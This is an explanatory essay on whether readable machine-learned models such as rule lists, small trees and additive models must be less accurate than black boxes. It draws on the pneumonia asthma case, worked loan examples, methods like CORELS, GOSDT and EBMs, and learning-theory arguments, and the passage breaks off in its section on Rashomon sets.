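# Accuracy versus readability in machine-learned rules, and the grey-box problem

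## The trade-off and the three kinds of model

A classifier assigns each case to one of a few categories, such as "high risk" or "low risk" for a patient. Machine-learning programs build classifiers from records of past cases. Some classifiers are short enough to fit on an index card, such as a handful of if-then rules. Others are neural networks or large collections of decision trees with hundreds, sometimes billions, of internal numbers, and nobody can follow how they get from input to answer. Researchers have long worried that opaque classifiers predict better, so that anyone who insists on a readable model must accept more mistakes.

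### The asthma rule

In the mid-1990s, researchers on the Cost-Effective HealthCare project at the University of Pittsburgh tried to work out which pneumonia patients doctors could safely treat at home. They trained several kinds of model to predict which patients would die. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) recounts the original study, which Rich Caruana had worked on.

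In their account, the neural networks predicted best. A neural network passes its inputs through layers of simple arithmetic units, and training adjusts the weights on the connections. The measure was the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen patient who died a higher risk score than a randomly chosen patient who lived. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. On one dataset the neural networks reached 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, an older statistical method that adds up weighted findings and converts the sum into a probability. On the other dataset, which covered 14,199 patients, the neural networks led by only about 0.02.

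The team was also testing a program that learns if-then rules. On one of the datasets, it produced the medically counterintuitive rule that patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying from pneumonia.

The rule described the data correctly. Hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that these patients died less often than others. Caruana (2017), in *Transparent ML*, added that asthmatics tend to seek care sooner. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have denied asthmatics the intensive care that had lowered their death rate.

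Asthma was one example of a wider problem with the data. Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995), in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, described the project's rule learner and warned that the records covered only people in hospital. A model trained on such records predicts the risk of dying with hospital care, but the decision was whether to give that care. Predicting a different outcome removes part of this problem. Cooper (2005), in *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia*, counted admission to intensive care as a "dire outcome" in itself, alongside death and severe complications, so being admitted there can no longer make a patient look safe.

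The team decided against using the neural networks on patients and chose logistic regression instead. That model had also learned the asthma pattern, but as a single weight that anyone could set to zero or reverse in sign. Nobody had seen the pattern inside the neural networks, but the team reasoned that networks trained on the same data must have learned it. The team could have repaired that one fault, for example by deleting the asthma column and retraining, but it could not find out which other faults needed repair. Caruana and colleagues give pregnancy as a hypothetical case. If pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, a network might have learned to send them home.

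Later work supports this worry. Caruana and colleagues fitted an additive model (one that sums a curve for each input, here with a few extra terms for pairs of inputs) to the 14,199 patients. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk, and so did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. Caruana noted in a conference abstract, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, that the rule learner of the 1990s had produced no rule about chest pain. Reading that one model had therefore exposed one misleading pattern in the data but missed others. The additive model also had the highest AUC in that comparison, 0.857, compared with 0.846 for a random forest (a large collection of trees that vote) and 0.843 for logistic regression.

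The neural networks' advantage is less clear in the original publication than in the retelling. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight methods on the same 14,199 patients. It measured each model's error rate as the share of its predicted survivors who died. Whether the models predicted survival for a tenth of the patients or six tenths, their error rates were within one percentage point of each other, and no method differed from logistic regression by a statistically significant amount. Confirming the small differences between methods would have taken between about 27,000 and 2.6 million cases, depending on the pair. The network in the study predicted a single outcome, whereas the retelling concerns "multitask" networks, which learn to predict several things at once, so both accounts can be right.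 But the claim that the neural networks won depends on the dataset, the network and the measure of performance.

### A loan example

The basic terms are easier to see in a smaller, invented case. A lender wants to predict which applicants will repay. It has records of past borrowers, with a few inputs for each one and the outcome. The learning program builds its classifier from one part of these records, the training data. The lender holds back the rest as test data, because a classifier can score well on its own training cases simply by memorising them. (The pneumonia team trained on 9,847 patients and tested on the other 4,352.) Suppose the program produces this:

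1. If the applicant missed two or more payments last year, predict "default".
2. Otherwise, if income is above $40,000, predict "repay".
3. Otherwise, predict "default".

"Repay" and "default" are the class labels, the categories that the classifier assigns. Each line is a rule, and together the lines form a rule list because the lender tries them in a fixed order. Here is how the list does on ten test cases.

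| Applicant | Missed payments | Income | Line that fires | Class label | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | $52,000 | 1 | default | defaulted |
| B | 0 | $61,000 | 2 | repay | repaid |
| C | 1 | $45,000 | 2 | repay | repaid |
| D | 0 | $28,000 | 3 | default | **repaid** |
| E | 2 | $30,000 | 1 | default | defaulted |
| F | 0 | $24,000 | 3 | default | defaulted |
| G | 1 | $70,000 | 2 | repay | **defaulted** |
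| H | 0 | $48,000 | 2 | repay | repaid |
| I | 0 | $35,000 | 3 | default | defaulted |
| J | 0 | $55,000 | 2 | repay | repaid |

The list is wrong about D and G and right about the other eight, so its accuracy, the share of new cases it classifies correctly, is 80 percent. The order of the lines matters because applicant A satisfies line 1 but also has an income above $40,000, and would get the label "repay" if the first two lines changed places. In a rule set, which has no order, both rules would apply to A and the lender would need a way to settle the conflict. The pneumonia rule learner weighted each rule's vote by its strength and chose "high risk" in a tie.

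A decision tree can represent the same classifier. The question at the top of the tree is about missed payments. One branch from it ends in "default", and the other leads to a question about income. Each path from the top to an end point is a rule.

The list is a readable model (also called a white box or interpretable model) because a person can follow its whole decision procedure. A black box is a model whose procedure is too complex to follow or is kept secret by its owner. Suppose a neural network trained on the same records gets nine of the ten applicants right. On these figures, the lender would make one more mistake in every ten decisions by using the list, but ten cases are far too few to tell whether the difference is real.

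Accuracy also gives the two mistakes equal weight, but the lender loses only some interest by turning D away and may lose the whole loan by lending to G. In the results of Ambrosino and colleagues on the pneumonia data, the most accurate rule set scored 89.9 percent by labelling nearly everyone low risk, including 422 of the 451 test patients who died. Labelling every patient low risk would have scored 89.6 percent. The clinicians wanted a death rate of about one percent among patients labelled low risk. The rule set that met this requirement was much better for their purpose, although its accuracy was 44.6 percent.

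### Breiman's dilemma

The best-known statement of the trade-off comes from the statistician Leo Breiman, one of the inventors of CART, a standard method for growing decision trees. In *Statistical Modeling*, Breiman (2001) called it the Occam dilemma, after the old advice to prefer simple explanations, and wrote that "accuracy generally requires more complex prediction methods." He gave trees an A+ for interpretability but only a B for prediction. To illustrate their interpretability, he described showing a tree of the causes of trial delays to an audience of Colorado judges. One of its splits singled out District N, and on the way out he heard one judge tell another that this confirmed what he had always thought of the people there.

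A random forest grows 50 or 100 trees, each built with some randomness, and lets them vote. Breiman gave forests an A+ for prediction and an F for interpretability, since nobody can trace a prediction through a hundred trees. His evidence was a comparison on ten datasets, in which the forest beat a single CART tree every time, though by widely varying margins. In recognising printed letters, the tree got 12.4 percent of test cases wrong and the forest 3.4 percent. On a diabetes dataset the figures were 25.3 and 24.2 percent, a difference many users would gladly accept for a model they can read. The comparison also doesn't show how forests would do against better trees than CART's, and Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, objects that Breiman judged simplicity only by linear models and unoptimised trees.

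Breiman's answer to the trade-off was to aim for accuracy first and examine the model afterwards. He argued that people want accurate information about how inputs relate to outcomes, and that a simple model is only one way to get it. He gave the example of a dataset of 155 hepatitis patients with 19 inputs. Logistic regression misclassified 17.4 percent of test patients, and its weights marked inputs 7 and 11 as important. A random forest misclassified 12.3 percent and marked inputs 12 and 17 as important. Breiman then ran logistic regression on input 12 alone, and the error fell to 15.7 percent, lower than with all 19 inputs. The readable model had been wrong about which inputs mattered, so a doctor would have learned little about hepatitis from its weights.

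That is a good argument against trusting a weak model just because it is easy to read, but the asthma case shows a limit of this argument. The test patients had received the same care as the training patients, so a more accurate model would have reproduced the asthma pattern more faithfully, and its test score would not have revealed the problem.

### Three things called a grey box

Combining a black box with a readable model might give both accurate predictions and an explanation of them. People call the result a grey box, but they mean different things by it. *An Engineer-Friendly Terminology of White, Black and Grey-Box Models* (Boos, Mälzer and colleagues, 2025) notes that the term has no clear definition and traces the confusion to a change in what the colours mean. Engineers traditionally used them to describe where the knowledge in a model came from, but in machine learning they have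 come to describe whether a person can follow the model.

In engineering, a grey box is a physical theory completed with data, and it can be entirely readable. For example, a tank of hot water cools at a rate proportional to the difference between its temperature and the room's. Physics supplies this equation, but the constant of proportionality depends on the tank, so the engineer estimates it from measurements.

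Pintelas, Livieris and Pintelas (2020), in *A Grey-Box Ensemble Model Exploiting Black-Box Accuracy and White-Box Intrinsic Interpretability*, instead train a readable model partly on class labels supplied by a black box, a technique known as self-labelling. The lender might have a thousand old applications with no recorded outcome, use a neural network to fill in "repay" or "default" where its predictions are most confident, and then train a decision tree on the enlarged data. The tree is as readable as any other, but the neural network that supplied some of its training labels is opaque.

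The same authors also use "grey" more loosely for any combination of black-box and readable models, such as a neural network and a linear regression that predict jointly. Such a system is only partly transparent, because the black box contributes to each answer. Boos and colleagues instead call a model "human-grey" if it comes from theory but has grown too complex to follow, like a large physical simulation, and "data-grey" if it comes from data but stays transparent. Their example of a data-grey model is the decision tree, which Pintelas and colleagues consider the most common white box. A claim that "grey-box models" match black boxes therefore means little unless the reader knows which kind was built.

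### Labels, names and the word "interpretable"

The word "label" causes similar confusion because it can mean either a class label or a part name. A class label is the classifier's output, such as "default" for the loan applicant. A part name is a word attached to one of the model's inputs or to something inside the model, such as "income" in line 2 of the rule list. A wrong class label is a wrong prediction, which a test can catch, whereas a wrong part name misleads the reader without changing any predictions.

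The pneumonia data contain a real example. The input "heart rate" is zero for 91 percent of the patients, which means that their heart rate was either normal or not recorded. A rule beginning "if heart rate is below 40" would mostly pick out these patients and might predict their survival very well, but a doctor who read it literally would think of patients close to death. Caruana and colleagues noticed the problem because their model's curve for heart rate had an odd shape, and they found that the data had no values between 40 and 120.

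"Interpretable" is also ambiguous. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2018) criticizes authors for using the word without defining it, and separates several properties that a model can have or lack independently. A model is *simulatable* if a person can work through the whole calculation in reasonable time, and *decomposable* if each input, weight and step makes sense on its own. *Algorithmic transparency* is a property of the learning method. For linear models, one can prove that training settles on a unique solution, but there is no such guarantee for deep neural networks. *Post hoc explanations* are produced after the fact and need not show how the model works.

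The three-line loan list is simulatable, and it is also decomposable as long as its "income" input is actual income. Cooper and colleagues report that their pneumonia rule sets had 90 to 427 rules, with an average of 204 rules and about 475 separate conditions. Their neural network had roughly 600 weights. A reader can understand any single rule, which made it possible to find the asthma rule. But the rule sets combined their rules by voting, so nobody could tell what a set would predict for a given asthmatic without checking all the other rules that applied. By the strict definition, these rule sets were not readable models. Lipton argues more generally that an unwieldy rule list or a deep tree may be less transparent than a compact neural network.

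Decomposable models can also mislead. In Lipton's example of a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes age or weak immunity. The weight is easy to read either way, but a reader who does not know what else is in the model can draw the wrong conclusion from it. Lipton observes that people give post hoc explanations for their own decisions, and that the way they decide may differ from the way they explain. Likewise, a fluent account of why the network turned down applicant D might help the lender without describing anything that happened in the network.

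This raises two questions that must be answered separately. The first is how many extra mistakes, if any, a hospital or a lender must accept to get a model that people can follow. The second is whether what people read is true of the model. They may be reading the rule that fired, the name of one of the model's parts, or the logic of a tree that learned its labels from a black box.

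## How readable rules are learned and what each restriction costs

A program that learns rules from past cases searches for a model of a permitted shape, such as a short list of rules or a small decision tree. It can lose accuracy because no model of that shape can represent the pattern in the data, or because there are too many models to try and it misses the best one. More computing can help with the second problem but not the first.

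### Greedy methods

CART and C4.5, the two classic tree learners, build a tree from the top down. The program tries every possible question about a single input ("is income above $40,000?", "is income above $41,000?" and so on) and keeps the one that best separates the classes. It then repeats this within each branch, using only the cases that reached the branch, until each group contains only one class or is too small to split.

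CART usually scores a question by Gini impurity. If a share p of a group repaid their loans, the group's impurity is 2p(1 − p), which is 0 when everyone had the same outcome and 0.5 when half of them repaid. C4.5 uses a related score from information theory.

This method is fast but greedy: the program picks whichever question looks best now and never changes that choice. Suppose a lender has records of 40 borrowers. Half have a monthly salary and half, such as farmers, have a seasonal income. Each borrower pays in monthly or yearly instalments, and repays in full only if the instalments match the timing of their income. Otherwise, they default. Home-owners also happen to repay more often.

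| Income | Instalments | Home-owners | Others | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salary | Monthly | 7 | 3 | all repaid |
| Seasonal | Yearly | 7 | 3 | all repaid |
| Salary | Yearly | 3 | 7 | all defaulted |
| Seasonal | Monthly | 3 | 7 | all defaulted |

Asking about income first looks useless, because half of the salaried borrowers repaid and so did half of the seasonal ones, so the impurity stays at 0.5. Asking about instalments does no better. The greedy program starts with home-ownership, because that question gives one group with 14 repayments and 6 defaults and another with 6 repayments and 14 defaults, which lowers the impurity to 0.42.

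If the lender allows only one more question on each path, that question cannot improve the tree's predictions. Among home-owners, 7 of the 10 salaried borrowers repaid, and so did 7 of the 10 seasonal ones. The question about instalments is just as uninformative. The finished tree misclassifies 12 of the 40 borrowers, whereas a tree of the same depth that splits on income and then instalments classifies all 40 correctly.

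With a third question on each path, the greedy tree can also classify everyone correctly, but it needs eight end points, or leaves, when four would be enough. A program that stops when no question lowers the impurity would stop before reaching this point. A reader would also see home-ownership at the top of the tree, although it makes no difference to repayment once the lender knows the income and the instalments.

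The example is contrived, and greedy learning may do better on real data. *Optimal or Greedy Decision Trees?* (2024) reviews a 1995 experiment in which Murthy and Salzberg generated data from known trees and compared those trees with the ones greedy learning produced. The longest path in the greedy trees was about twice as long as in the true ones, but the average path length, weighted by the number of cases following each path, was very close to the best possible. Accuracy hardly fell for larger true trees when the researchers increased the number of training cases in line with tree size. In that experiment, the main drawback of greedy search was that it made trees harder to read. The review adds that comparisons of greedy and optimal methods differ in design and sometimes in conclusion, and that a fair one would tune both and compare them at the same tree size as well as without a size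 limit.

CART grows a large tree and then prunes branches, weighing the training error against a penalty for each leaf. Pruning only removes branches, so it can't replace a bad split at the top of the tree.

RIPPER, short for Repeated Incremental Pruning to Produce Error Reduction, learns rules by covering the data one rule at a time. It normally writes rules for the rarer class, say "default":

1. Start with an empty rule and add the condition that best picks out defaulters, then another, until the rule catches almost nobody else.
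2. Trim conditions that don't help on cases held back for this purpose.
3. Remove every case that the rule covers, and learn the next rule from the rest.
4. When no further rule is worth adding, give all remaining cases the label "repay".

RIPPER is greedy both in choosing the conditions within a rule and in choosing the rules. It also learns later rules from fewer examples. If 200 of 1,000 borrowers defaulted and the first three rules catch 180 of them, only 20 defaulters are left for learning the fourth.

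### Exact methods

An exact method finds the best model of its shape and proves that nothing better exists. This requires a definition of "best" that includes size, since otherwise the best list would simply be a very long one. CORELS, which learns rule lists, minimises this quantity:

objective = (mistakes ÷ training cases) + λ × (number of rules)

The user sets λ (lambda), the penalty for each rule in the list. With 1,000 cases and λ = 0.01, one more rule adds 0.01 to the objective, as much as ten more mistakes would. An extra rule therefore lowers the objective only if it removes more than ten errors. If it removes exactly ten, the longer and shorter lists tie.

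A rule that applies to only eight of the 1,000 cases can correct at most eight mistakes, too few to offset this penalty, so the best list will never contain it, however reliable it is. A hospital that wants a rule for a rare condition has to lower λ or write the rule by hand.

*Computing the Collection of Good Models for Rule Lists* (2022) gives a worst-case formula for the number of rule lists CORELS might have to visit. With two class labels and 100 candidate conditions, the number is 2⁵ × 100⁴, or 3.2 billion, for lists of four rules and a default. Allowing a fifth rule multiplies that by 200.

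*Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017) describes how CORELS avoids most of this work with a technique called branch and bound. The program builds lists from the top, one rule at a time. Later rules can't correct the mistakes of earlier ones, because the first rule that matches a case determines its prediction. The mistakes made by the opening rules, plus the penalty for those rules, are therefore a lower bound on the objective of every list that starts with them.

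Suppose the best list found so far has three rules and makes 120 mistakes on 1,000 cases, so its objective is 0.12 + 0.03 = 0.15. The program then reaches an opening of two rules that already makes 135 mistakes. Its bound is 0.135 + 0.02 = 0.155, so no list that starts with these two rules can have an objective below 0.15, and the program discards tens of thousands of four-rule lists without evaluating them.

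Another two-rule opening makes 125 mistakes, which gives a bound of 0.145, so the program keeps it. But a third rule would raise the bound to 0.155, so the program only has to check whether the opening plus a default label makes fewer than five further mistakes. It can also rule out lists of 15 or more rules, which would score at least 0.15 even if they made no mistakes.

A better current list makes all these tests stricter, so it helps to start CORELS from a decent list found by a faster method. *Learning Hybrid Interpretable Models* (2023) explains that CORELS also saves work by keeping only the best ordering of each set of rules, and that the order in which it explores openings can affect its speed but not its final answer, given enough time and memory. Time or memory can run out, though, and *Fairwashing* (2019) notes that on data with many inputs, CORELS can stop after a set number of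 openings. The list it returns may then fall short of the best.

GOSDT does the same for trees, with λ as the penalty for each leaf. According to *Generalized and Scalable Optimal Sparse Decision Trees* (2020), it treats each group of cases that a tree could isolate as a separate subproblem and stores it once. In the lender's data, asking about salary and then monthly instalments isolates the same ten people as asking in the opposite order, so the program solves that group only once. For each group, it keeps a lower and an upper bound on the best achievable objective, and it stops working on the group when the two meet. Any change in a group's bounds passes at once to the larger groups that contain it, so the program can drop questions early if they can't lead to the best tree.

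On the 40 borrowers with λ = 0.01, the four-leaf tree has an objective of 0.04, and the two-leaf tree that splits only on home-ownership has 0.32. The four-leaf tree has the lower objective until λ reaches 0.15. Its first split, on income, removes no mistakes by itself, so a greedy program rejects it. GOSDT keeps it because the penalty applies to the finished tree, which has three more leaves than a one-leaf tree and makes 20 fewer mistakes.

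All of this depends on tight bounds. *Optimal Sparse Regression Trees* (2022), which adapts GOSDT to predicting numbers such as house prices, uses a bound based on clustering. A tree with five leaves sorts the cases into five groups, so it can't fit the outcomes better than the best division of the outcomes into five clusters, ignoring the inputs. That division is quick to compute, and using it as a bound substantially shortened the search.

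"Optimal" here means optimal only for the training data, the chosen λ and the available conditions. CORELS and GOSDT both need yes-or-no inputs, so someone must first split income at thresholds. If the only thresholds are $40,000 and $60,000 but the real break is at $50,000, the result will be mediocre even though it is provably optimal.

Offering more thresholds slows the search. To speed it up, *Fast Sparse Decision Tree Optimization via Reference Ensembles* (2021) first trains a black box made of boosted trees, each of which corrects the errors of those before it. It then uses the black box to guess which parts of the search GOSDT can skip. This version generally reached a given accuracy sooner than a commercial tool for optimal trees, both on COMPAS, a set of US criminal-justice records, and on FICO, a set of credit records. The resulting tree is as readable as before, but a wrong guess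 can rule out the best tree, which weakens the guarantee of finding it.

*Learning Fair Rule Lists* (2019) points out that rule lists can express more than trees of comparable size and so can be more compact. For example, the lender's four-leaf tree becomes two rules and a fallback: if salary and monthly, predict repayment; if seasonal and yearly, predict repayment; otherwise, predict default.

### Weighted rules

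A list or a tree applies one rule to each case, while RuleFit, a method from 2008, can combine several. It grows many trees, turns their paths into rules, and treats each rule as a new input that is 1 when the rule applies and 0 otherwise. It then fits a linear model to the rules and the original inputs, with a penalty that pushes most of the weights to zero. To make a prediction, the model adds up the weights of the rules that apply.

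*SR4-Fit* (Murali Krishnan and Hougen, 2026) changes the last step. Its program keeps two copies of the weights, β, which fits the data, and w, which determines which rules are kept. A second penalty, of strength κ, pulls the copies together. In each round, the program updates β and then shrinks every weight towards zero by λ/κ to get w. If λ/κ is 0.2, a weight of 0.9 becomes 0.7 and a weight of 0.15 becomes 0. The program drops rules whose weights end at zero. Here λ penalizes the size of the weights, so it can't be converted directly into mistakes per rule.

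The researchers tested SR4-Fit in 30 trials on each dataset. They scored predictions by F1, which combines the share of positive predictions that were right with the share of actual positives that the model found. On US House election data, the average F1 was 0.915 for SR4-Fit, 0.887 for RuleFit, 0.911 for a single decision tree and 0.944 for a random forest. On six public classification datasets, the averages were 0.816, 0.812, 0.775 and 0.832, in the same order.

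They also used the Dice–Sørensen index to measure stability, or how much the rules from two training runs overlap. The index is twice the number of shared rules divided by the total number of rules in both sets, so it runs from 0 to 1. On a breast cancer dataset, SR4-Fit scored 0.44 with about 21 rules, so two runs shared roughly nine rules. Single trees scored between 0.002 and 0.06 on the six datasets. These scores may overstate the difference, because a slight shift in a threshold can make a tree look entirely new if the index counts only identical rules.

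Murali Krishnan and Hougen present SR4-Fit as more stable and compact than RuleFit. This was true on some of the election data, but on the six public classification datasets the two methods had identical stability, number of rules (16 to 57) and number of conditions per rule, to the last decimal. SR4-Fit's new step probably selected the same rules there and changed only their weights. F1 rose by less than half a point. SR4-Fit also has to train a separate forest for every class before it selects rules.

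Weighted rules are harder to read together than one at a time. One SR4-Fit rule picks out districts where Democrats previously won at most 48.7 percent of the vote and Republicans more than 45.5 percent. It usually pointed to a Republican win, as expected, but in several trials it had a negative weight and pointed to a Democratic win. The researchers attribute this to the districts involved, whose residents were older, whiter and better educated. The weight may instead have been correcting for other rules that applied to the same districts, much as the weight on vaccination in Lipton's flu model depends on what else the model includes. A reader who sees only this rule can't tell which explanation is right.

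### Additive models

An additive model drops rules in favour of curves. The best-known version is the explainable boosting machine (EBM), which Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019), in *InterpretML*, describe. Its prediction is a sum:

score = baseline + f₁(input 1) + f₂(input 2) + … + a few terms for pairs of inputs

Each f is a curve that the program stores as a lookup table. Suppose the baseline score for default is −1.5, three missed payments add 1.2, and an income of $52,000 subtracts 0.4. The total score is −0.7, and the usual conversion, 1 ÷ (1 + e^0.7), gives a default risk of about 33 percent. The lender can see how much each input contributed to the score.

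The program learns the curves by adjusting one input's curve at a time, very slightly, to reduce the remaining error. It cycles through the inputs thousands of times. The steps are so small that the order of the inputs doesn't matter, and inputs that carry similar information each receive part of the effect. The program then searches for pairs of inputs that matter jointly and adds terms for them.

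For the borrowers with salaries and seasonal incomes, a model with only single curves fits flat curves for income and instalments, because neither has any effect on average. It relies on home-ownership instead and makes 12 mistakes, like the greedy tree. Adding one pair term for income and instalments removes all 12. But a model limited to single curves and pair terms still can't capture a pattern that appears only when three inputs are taken together.

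The curves in an explainable boosting machine (EBM) can follow a gradual rise in risk that a rule with one threshold would have to cut in two. On a heart disease dataset of 303 patients, Nori and colleagues report an AUC of 0.916 for the EBM and 0.890 for a random forest. On 32,561 census records, the EBM tied with the best boosted trees at 0.928. On credit card fraud it scored 0.975, slightly behind logistic regression at 0.979 and XGBoost, a popular boosted-tree program, at 0.981. However, they ran everything with default settings, and one boosted-tree program scored only 0.685 on the fraud data, so these figures are weak evidence of how well each method performs when tuned. The EBM took somewhat longer to train than similar methods, but its predictions are very fast because they need only lookups and additions.

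An EBM with 14 inputs has 14 curves to read, plus a heat map for each pair in the model. A person can check any prediction by hand. They may not be able to keep all 14 curves in mind, but they can inspect each one separately, which was enough to expose the asthma pattern in the pneumonia data.

### Evolved rules and Boolean synthesis

A learning classifier system breeds its rules. Shiraishi, Hayamizu and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Rule Representation With Four-Parameter Beta Distribution for Learning Classifier Systems*, use a version that starts with no rules and works through the training cases many times:

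1. Take a case and collect the rules whose conditions match it.
2. Among these, collect the rules that predict the right class. If they match too weakly, create a new rule around the case.
3. Update each matching rule's record. A rule's fitness is its support for its own class minus its support for the others, divided by its experience.
4. From time to time, pick two rules that predicted correctly, mix and mutate copies of them, and add the offspring to the population.
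5. Let an accurate general rule absorb more specific ones, and delete rules when the population exceeds 2,000.

The rules that match a new case vote on its class, and fitter rules count for more. Because each rule covers its own region of the data, the method works well when inputs matter only in combination. One artificial test had 20 inputs, some of which determine which of the others gives the answer. After 50 passes through the data, the new system classified 96 percent of test cases correctly, compared with 55 percent for a standard system whose rules are plain intervals. After 300 passes, the standard system reached 97 percent. Much of the gain on this test was therefore in learning speed, and that gain was smaller in running time than in passes, because each run of the new system took almost twice as long.

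The new system ended with a population of between 1,077 and 1,871 rules on 24 of the 25 datasets. On the other, which has only 80 cases, it kept about 457 rules, more than six per training case, and classified 62 percent of test cases correctly. Shiraishi and colleagues reply that later processing can remove many redundant rules and that only the matching rules contribute to each decision. Both points are fair, but a reader who wants to know what the system would do with a new kind of patient must still search the whole population.

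A logic learning machine encodes each input as a string of bits and looks for a Boolean formula that is true for the cases of one class and false for the others. The formula is a series of alternatives, each joining several conditions with "and", and each alternative becomes a rule. More than one rule can apply to the same case. As with CORELS, turning numbers into bits loses some detail.

Sirocchi and Verda (2025), in *Enhancing interpretability of rule-based classifiers through feature graphs*, use two measures from this method to judge a rule. Covering is the share of cases in the rule's predicted class that satisfy the rule, and error is the share of other cases that do. In the ten-applicant loan example, the rule about two or more missed payments matches two of the five defaulters and none of the five who repaid, so its covering is 40 percent and its error is zero. The condition "income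 above $40,000", used alone to predict "repay", has a covering of 80 percent and an error of 40 percent. A rule's relevance is its covering multiplied by one minus its error, which gives 0.40 for the first rule and 0.48 for the second. Verda works for Rulex, whose software the study used for its logic learning machines.

### When rules stop being readable

Sirocchi and Verda observe that rule-based models often grow to hundreds of rules, which makes it hard to see which inputs matter. They draw a graph in which each input is a point and a thick line joins inputs that work together in important rules. For a diabetes dataset, the graphs for four different rule learners all showed blood glucose as the most important input. The graph is a useful summary, but people can no longer read the model itself directly. It shows a link between glucose and age, for example, but not the prediction for a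 50-year-old with raised glucose.

Any limit on how many rules a readable model can have is a judgement call. Sirocchi and Verda, for example, stopped at 15 when they extracted rules from a neural network, to keep the result readable. A better guide is how much a person has to check, which depends on how the rules fit together. With a balanced tree of 256 leaves, the reader can decide any case by answering eight questions. A list of 256 rules may need many more checks, but the reader can stop at the first rule that applies. If 256 rules vote, as the pneumonia rules did, the reader has to check all of them and add up the result. All three models are hard to understand as a whole.

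Small models can also fail because their rules apply to too few cases. Antony, Sankaran and colleagues (2026), in *Learning High Coverage Discriminative Parsimonious Rulesets*, measure coverage, the share of cases that meet the conditions of at least one rule. The other cases get a default label. In the loan example, lines 1 and 2 cover seven of the ten applicants and line 3 is the default, so coverage is 70 percent. Across 12 datasets, average coverage was 31 percent for RIPPER and 35 percent for IDS, an earlier method that balances accuracy against several measures of simplicity. On census data about income, the IDS rules covered 6 percent of people. The model was still 81 percent accurate because nearly everyone got the default label, which was correct for most of them.

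The researchers argue that a default decision gives a person no explanation, which seems too strong for problems with two classes. RIPPER leaves one class to the default by design, and "none of the seven rules for predicting non-repayment applied to you" fully explains why someone got a loan. A default decision is less helpful to someone who was refused because no rule for predicting repayment applied, since it gives no particular reason.

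Their own method, CDPR, maximizes coverage and treats everything else as a limit. It takes between 160 and about 1,500 candidate rules from boosted trees and keeps the accurate enough ones with few conditions. It then picks the rule that covers the most cases, discards the rules that overlap with it too much, and repeats until it has the permitted number, at most 12. The search is greedy, but if none of the candidate rules overlap heavily, the result is guaranteed to cover at least 63 percent as many cases as the best possible choice, though the guarantee doesn't extend to accuracy.

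| Average over 12 datasets | CDPR | IDS | RIPPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 85% | 82% | 80% |
| Coverage | 97% | 35% | 31% |
| Number of rules | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| Most conditions in a rule | 4 | 4 | 5 |

On these datasets, higher coverage came with no loss of accuracy. CDPR also came within three percentage points of a random forest on every dataset and matched or beat it on seven. But Antony and colleagues limited the forest's trees to between three and seven levels of questions. Forests usually grow much deeper trees, so this one may have been less accurate than it could have been.

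Doubling the number of candidate rules roughly quadruples the computation needed to choose among them during training. A faster variant, whose computation grows almost in proportion to the number of candidates, averaged 91 percent coverage and 84 percent accuracy.

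## Why a simple model can match a complex one, and when it cannot

Breiman's dilemma has a simple mathematical basis. Let H be the set of models a learning program can choose from, and H′ the subset that people can read. Every model in H′ is also in H, so the best readable model can match the accuracy of the best model in H but can't exceed it.

A program doesn't necessarily find the best model in its class, though, because it learns from a limited sample. Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, write the error of a learned model as a sum:

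error on new cases = lowest possible error in the class + shortfall from learning on a sample

A larger class of models tends to have a lower best possible error, but the model chosen in training tends to fall further short of that best, because a larger class contains more models that fit the training cases by luck. Suppose the best possible forest is wrong about 10 percent of loan applicants and the best possible rule list about 12 percent. With 200 records, the forest program might end up 6 points above its best and the list program 2 points above, so the list would have the lower error, 14 percent compared with 16. With 200,000 records, both gaps would be nearly zero, and the forest's error would be lower by almost 2 points.

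The shortfall shrinks roughly as √(d/m) or faster, where m is the number of training cases and d, the VC dimension, is the largest number of cases that the class can label in every possible way. If some model in the class gets nearly everything right, the rate improves to about d/m. With 10,000 training cases, and ignoring constant factors, a large class with d = 100 and a near-perfect model in it has a shortfall of about 1 percent, while a small class with d = 9 and no such model may have one of about 3 percent. The large class can therefore have both a more accurate best model and a smaller shortfall.

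Dziugaite and colleagues conclude that almost any relationship between accuracy and readability can arise. The relationship a lender finds depends on how much data it has and on the gap between its best readable model and its best model of any kind. Researchers who dispute the trade-off mostly disagree about how large that gap is on real problems.

### The claim that the trade-off is a myth

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University who helped develop CORELS and GOSDT, has argued for years that the accuracy gap between simple and complex models is usually small. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) calls it a myth that there is "necessarily" a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. This claim allows for a trade-off on some problems, and she applies it mainly to structured data with meaningful inputs, such as a count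 of missed payments. She criticizes a diagram from DARPA, the US military's research agency, that shows accuracy falling smoothly as models become easier to explain. The diagram has no units on its axes and no data behind it.

She also gives a reason readability might raise accuracy. On a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, algorithms differed by at most 1 percent on any fixed version of the data. Reading the models helped her team correct the data and drop false assumptions, which improved the predictions much more than switching algorithms did. The inequality between H and H′ doesn't cover this case because it applies to programs that learn from the same records.

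### Many good models

*Rashomon* is a 1950 film by Akira Kurosawa in which four people give conflicting accounts of the same crime. Breiman borrowed the title for a common situation in statistics, in which many different models fit the same data about equally well. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, built a mathematical argument on it. For a class of models F and a margin θ, they define

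Rashomon set: R(θ) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + θ }

Rashomon ratio = size of R(θ) ÷ size of F

where L(f) is the average loss of model f on the training data (its error rate, for instance) and f* is the model with the lowest loss. If the best of 100,000 models is wrong on 27 percent of cases and θ is 0.01, the set contains every model that is wrong on at most 28 percent. If there are 1,000 of these, the ratio is 1 percent.

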